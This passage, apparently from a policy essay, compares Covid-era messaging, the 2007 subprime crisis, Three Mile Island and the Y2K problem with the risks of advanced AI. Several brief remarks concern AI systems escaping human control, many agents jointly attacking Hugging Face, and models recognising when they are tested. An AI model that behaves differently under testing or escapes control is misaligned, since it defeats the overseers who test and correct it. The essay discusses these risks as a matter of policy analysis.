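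The researchers then compared counties, allowing for age, income, politics and many other factors. Counties where Hannity's audience was larger relative to Carlson's by one standard deviation (roughly a typical difference between counties) had 4% more deaths by 28 March and 9% more by 11 April. But people inclined to ignore the virus might also have preferred Hannity. To address this, the researchers used local viewing habits. If many people in an area turn on the television during Hannity's hour to watch something else, and Fox is popular there at other times of the evening, more people are likely to watch Hannity for reasons unrelated to the virus. This method gave much larger differences in deaths, 26% on 28 March and 38% a week later.

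The larger figures are less certain because they depend on the assumption that viewing habits affected deaths only through these two programmes, and the estimate for 11 April (33%) was not statistically significant at the 5% level. The figures also cover only the first weeks of the pandemic, when counts were low, and concern television presenters rather than a president. But a few days could plausibly have mattered this much, because if infections double every three days, a week's delay multiplies them by about five.

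Covid deaths cannot be reversed, but officials could count cases within weeks and change their advice. AI could resemble the pandemic if dangerous abilities grow quickly while the damage is still small. But people could protect themselves from the virus by washing their hands and avoiding crowds, and they have no similar way to protect themselves from a loss of control over AI. Honest information about that danger helps mainly when voters, lawmakers and companies act on it. Warnings about cyberattacks are more like those about Covid, since a hospital that takes them seriously can repair its software and back up its records.

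### Subprime mortgages and the fear of panic

Trump's wish to avoid a panic has a respectable basis in banking, where fear alone can cause the disaster. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $90 and has made loans that will pay $100 if it can wait, but only $70 if it has to sell them at once. If depositors stay calm, they all get their money. If they all demand it today, the bank raises $70 and the last in the queue get nothing, so anyone who expects the others to withdraw should withdraw too. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig described this mechanism in 1983. A central banker who truthfully says that the bank is sound can prevent its collapse. But if the loans will never pay more than $80, reassurance only postpones the failure and lets the best-informed depositors withdraw at the others' expense.

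Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve, faced a problem of this kind in 2007, when borrowers with weak credit records were falling behind on their "subprime" mortgages and several lenders had failed. In *The economic outlook*, his testimony to Congress on 28 March, Bernanke (2007) put economic growth at roughly 2% a year. He said the effect of the subprime problems on the wider economy "seems likely to be contained", though he thought they needed close watching, according to Fox News' *Federal Reserve Chairman Ben Bernanke Says Mortgage Troubles Warrant Close Watching*. His reason, reprinted in Slope of Hope's blog post *Reassuring Words from 2007*, was that borrowers with good credit and those with fixed-rate loans were still paying on time.

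This was true, and the amounts at stake looked manageable. That July Bernanke cited estimates of $50 billion to $100 billion in subprime losses, less than 1% of a year's GDP. He underestimated how the financial system would spread them. A firm that owns $100 of assets and has borrowed $96 to buy them is insolvent once they lose more than 4% of their value. Many large firms had borrowed nearly that heavily, often for only days at a time. When their lenders couldn't tell which firms held the bad mortgages, they stopped lending to sound firms as well. This was a run by financial companies instead of ordinary depositors.

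Bernanke doesn't seem to have hidden what he knew. Transcripts of the Fed's private meetings, released in 2013, show that officials underestimated the danger there too. His statement was therefore a mistaken judgement, whereas Trump's early statements about Covid contradicted his private view. Bernanke had also hedged his statement, which made it easier to correct. At a later hearing of the Joint Economic Committee, Senator Charles Schumer told him that the subprime mess had "proved to be a contagion". By April 2008 Bernanke was saying openly that a recession was possible, and The Washington Times (2008) described him as far more frank than his predecessors.

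A warning in March 2007 that large banks might fail could have started the run, so the authorities had a strong reason to choose their words carefully. Regulators could still have examined which firms were exposed and made them raise more capital before a crisis. The Washington Times (2007) reported that Bernanke told Congress the Fed was considering national rules against abusive lending but feared that regulatory overkill would make it hard for people to buy homes. The Fed adopted such rules in July 2008, after lenders had made the worst loans.

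Most of the economic damage was reversible, but only slowly. Unemployment was 4.4% when Bernanke testified, reached 10% in October 2009 and did not return to 4.4% until 2017. Regulators could easily measure missed payments but knew much less about the connections between firms. Testing AI models one at a time has a similar weakness, because it can miss what happens when hundreds of agents work together, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face.

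The comparison with bank runs fails for two reasons. Fear can cause a bank run, but it can't make an AI system escape, so the argument for reassuring the public applies to AI companies' share prices but not to the technical danger. The government was also able to stop the 2008 run by lending to banks and buying their shares, but it has no equivalent remedy for an AI system that people have lost control of.

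### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor's core melted. The building around the reactor stayed intact. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, about 2 million people nearby received an average of about 1 millirem of extra radiation, a fraction of the dose from a chest X-ray. Most later studies found no clear increase in cancer, although some researchers dispute this.

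The nuclear industry had a warning before the Three Mile Island accident. In September 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the cooling. That reactor was running at low power, and they found the fault in time. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors urged it to send plants clearer instructions, but the company had not done so before the accident. In 2026, OpenAI's staff similarly failed to see how serious their early alarms were.

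People who fear an AI accident often cite the aftermath of Three Mile Island, because an accident that killed nobody appears to have set back the whole nuclear industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing full-power operating licences for about a year. It then required new training, new equipment and redesigned control rooms, including at plants that were half built. In a 2016 study of construction costs, Jessica Lovering and colleagues found that the reactors under construction at the time of the accident typically took 2.2 times as long to build as earlier ones and cost 2.8 times as much, not counting interest.

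The accident doesn't fully explain the industry's decline, however. In the same study, among plants finished before the accident, costs nearly tripled between reactors begun in 1967 and those begun in 1972. Growth in demand for electricity fell from about 7% a year to about 3% after the oil shock of 1973, while borrowing became more expensive. Utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered from 1974 to 1978. Nathan Hultman and Jonathan Koomey calculated in 2013 that about 40% of all American cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before Three Mile Island. France, where a state-owned utility built many copies of a few designs, kept building throughout the 1980s. The accident and the new rules probably made an existing decline worse and harder to reverse.

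The lost plants also had a cost in health. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in 2007 that coal power in Europe caused about 24.5 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, compared with about 2.8 for gas and 0.05 for nuclear power. A large reactor produces about 7 terawatt-hours a year, so one that replaced coal would prevent

7 × 24.5 ≈ 170 deaths a year

If, for illustration, 20 of the cancelled American reactors had replaced coal for 30 years, they would have prevented about 100,000 deaths. That estimate is probably too high, because American coal plants became cleaner and slower growth in demand meant that the country didn't need every plant. But replacing nuclear power with coal does harm health. After safety concerns shut two nuclear plants in the Tennessee Valley in 1985, coal replaced almost all of their output, and Edson Severnini found that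 average birth weight fell by about 5% in the areas where coal burning increased most.

This is good evidence for the administration's claim that caution can kill. It also supports the critics' claim that an accident can destroy the gains from a technology, since the accident prompted much of the expensive caution. Rules that change during construction cost builders far more than rules they know from the start. Closer supervision did not always reduce output. In 1979 the nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspectors rate every plant and whose ratings affect what owners pay for insurance. American reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum output around 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s, partly because of better management and longer experience, and partly because safer plants shut down less often.

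The Accord's outside auditors could play a similar part for AI if insurers or regulators acted on their findings. New rules should also be cheaper for AI developers to follow, since developers replace their models every few months and don't have to rebuild a power station. But copies of a faulty model may be running in thousands of companies, whereas a reactor accident happens in one place. An accident can also damage an industry for longer than the clean-up takes. Workers finished most of the clean-up at Three Mile Island in 14 years, but no American utility started up a reactor ordered after the accident until 2023.

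### The year 2000 problem

Programmers had long saved memory by storing years as two digits, so in January 2000 many computers would read "00" as 1900. Banks might miscalculate interest, and equipment that relied on dates might stop. The Commerce Department estimated that American companies and governments would spend about $100 billion on repairs over several years, equal to about 1% of one year's GDP. President Bill Clinton put John Koskinen in charge of the federal effort. Congress protected companies from some lawsuits if they shared information about the fault in good faith, and the Securities and Exchange Commission made public companies report how well prepared they were.

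Very little went wrong because of the Y2K computer bug. The Pentagon lost the ability to process some satellite intelligence for several hours. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave 154 of them wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome. People have since cited Y2K both as an example of successful preparation and as a costly false alarm.

Sceptics such as the Australian economist John Quiggin point out that countries that did much less, including Italy and Russia, also had few serious problems, as did many small firms that hardly prepared. Defenders reply that these countries depended less on old custom-built programs and benefited from repairs paid for elsewhere, because software companies sent the same corrected versions to customers worldwide. Both sides are probably partly right. A small firm could often wait for a program to fail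 and then fix it, but a bank that did so would have risked losing track of millions of accounts at once. The $100 billion would have been worth spending to remove a one-in-ten chance of a $1 trillion loss, but the quiet New Year can't show how likely such a loss was.

The alarm didn't kill the technology, either. Many companies replaced old systems instead of repairing them, so some of the money bought better computers.

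AI resembles the year 2000 problem in that many organisations share the same software and can share the repairs. If precautions against an AI catastrophe succeed, people will also find it hard to tell whether they were necessary. But engineers in 1999 knew what the fault was and exactly when it would occur, and they could test for it by setting a computer's clock forward. Nobody knows when, or whether, an AI system will become able to escape human control, and some models can recognise when they are being tested. Precautions are therefore harder to target and more likely to involve some waste, but waiting for the first failure is also riskier.

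Officials in 1999 also worried about panic, particularly that people would empty their bank accounts before New Year, but they didn't call the problem a hoax. Koskinen advised households to prepare as they would for a winter storm, and the Federal Reserve stored an extra $50 billion in banknotes in case people wanted them. Few did, and anyone who went to the bank could get cash.
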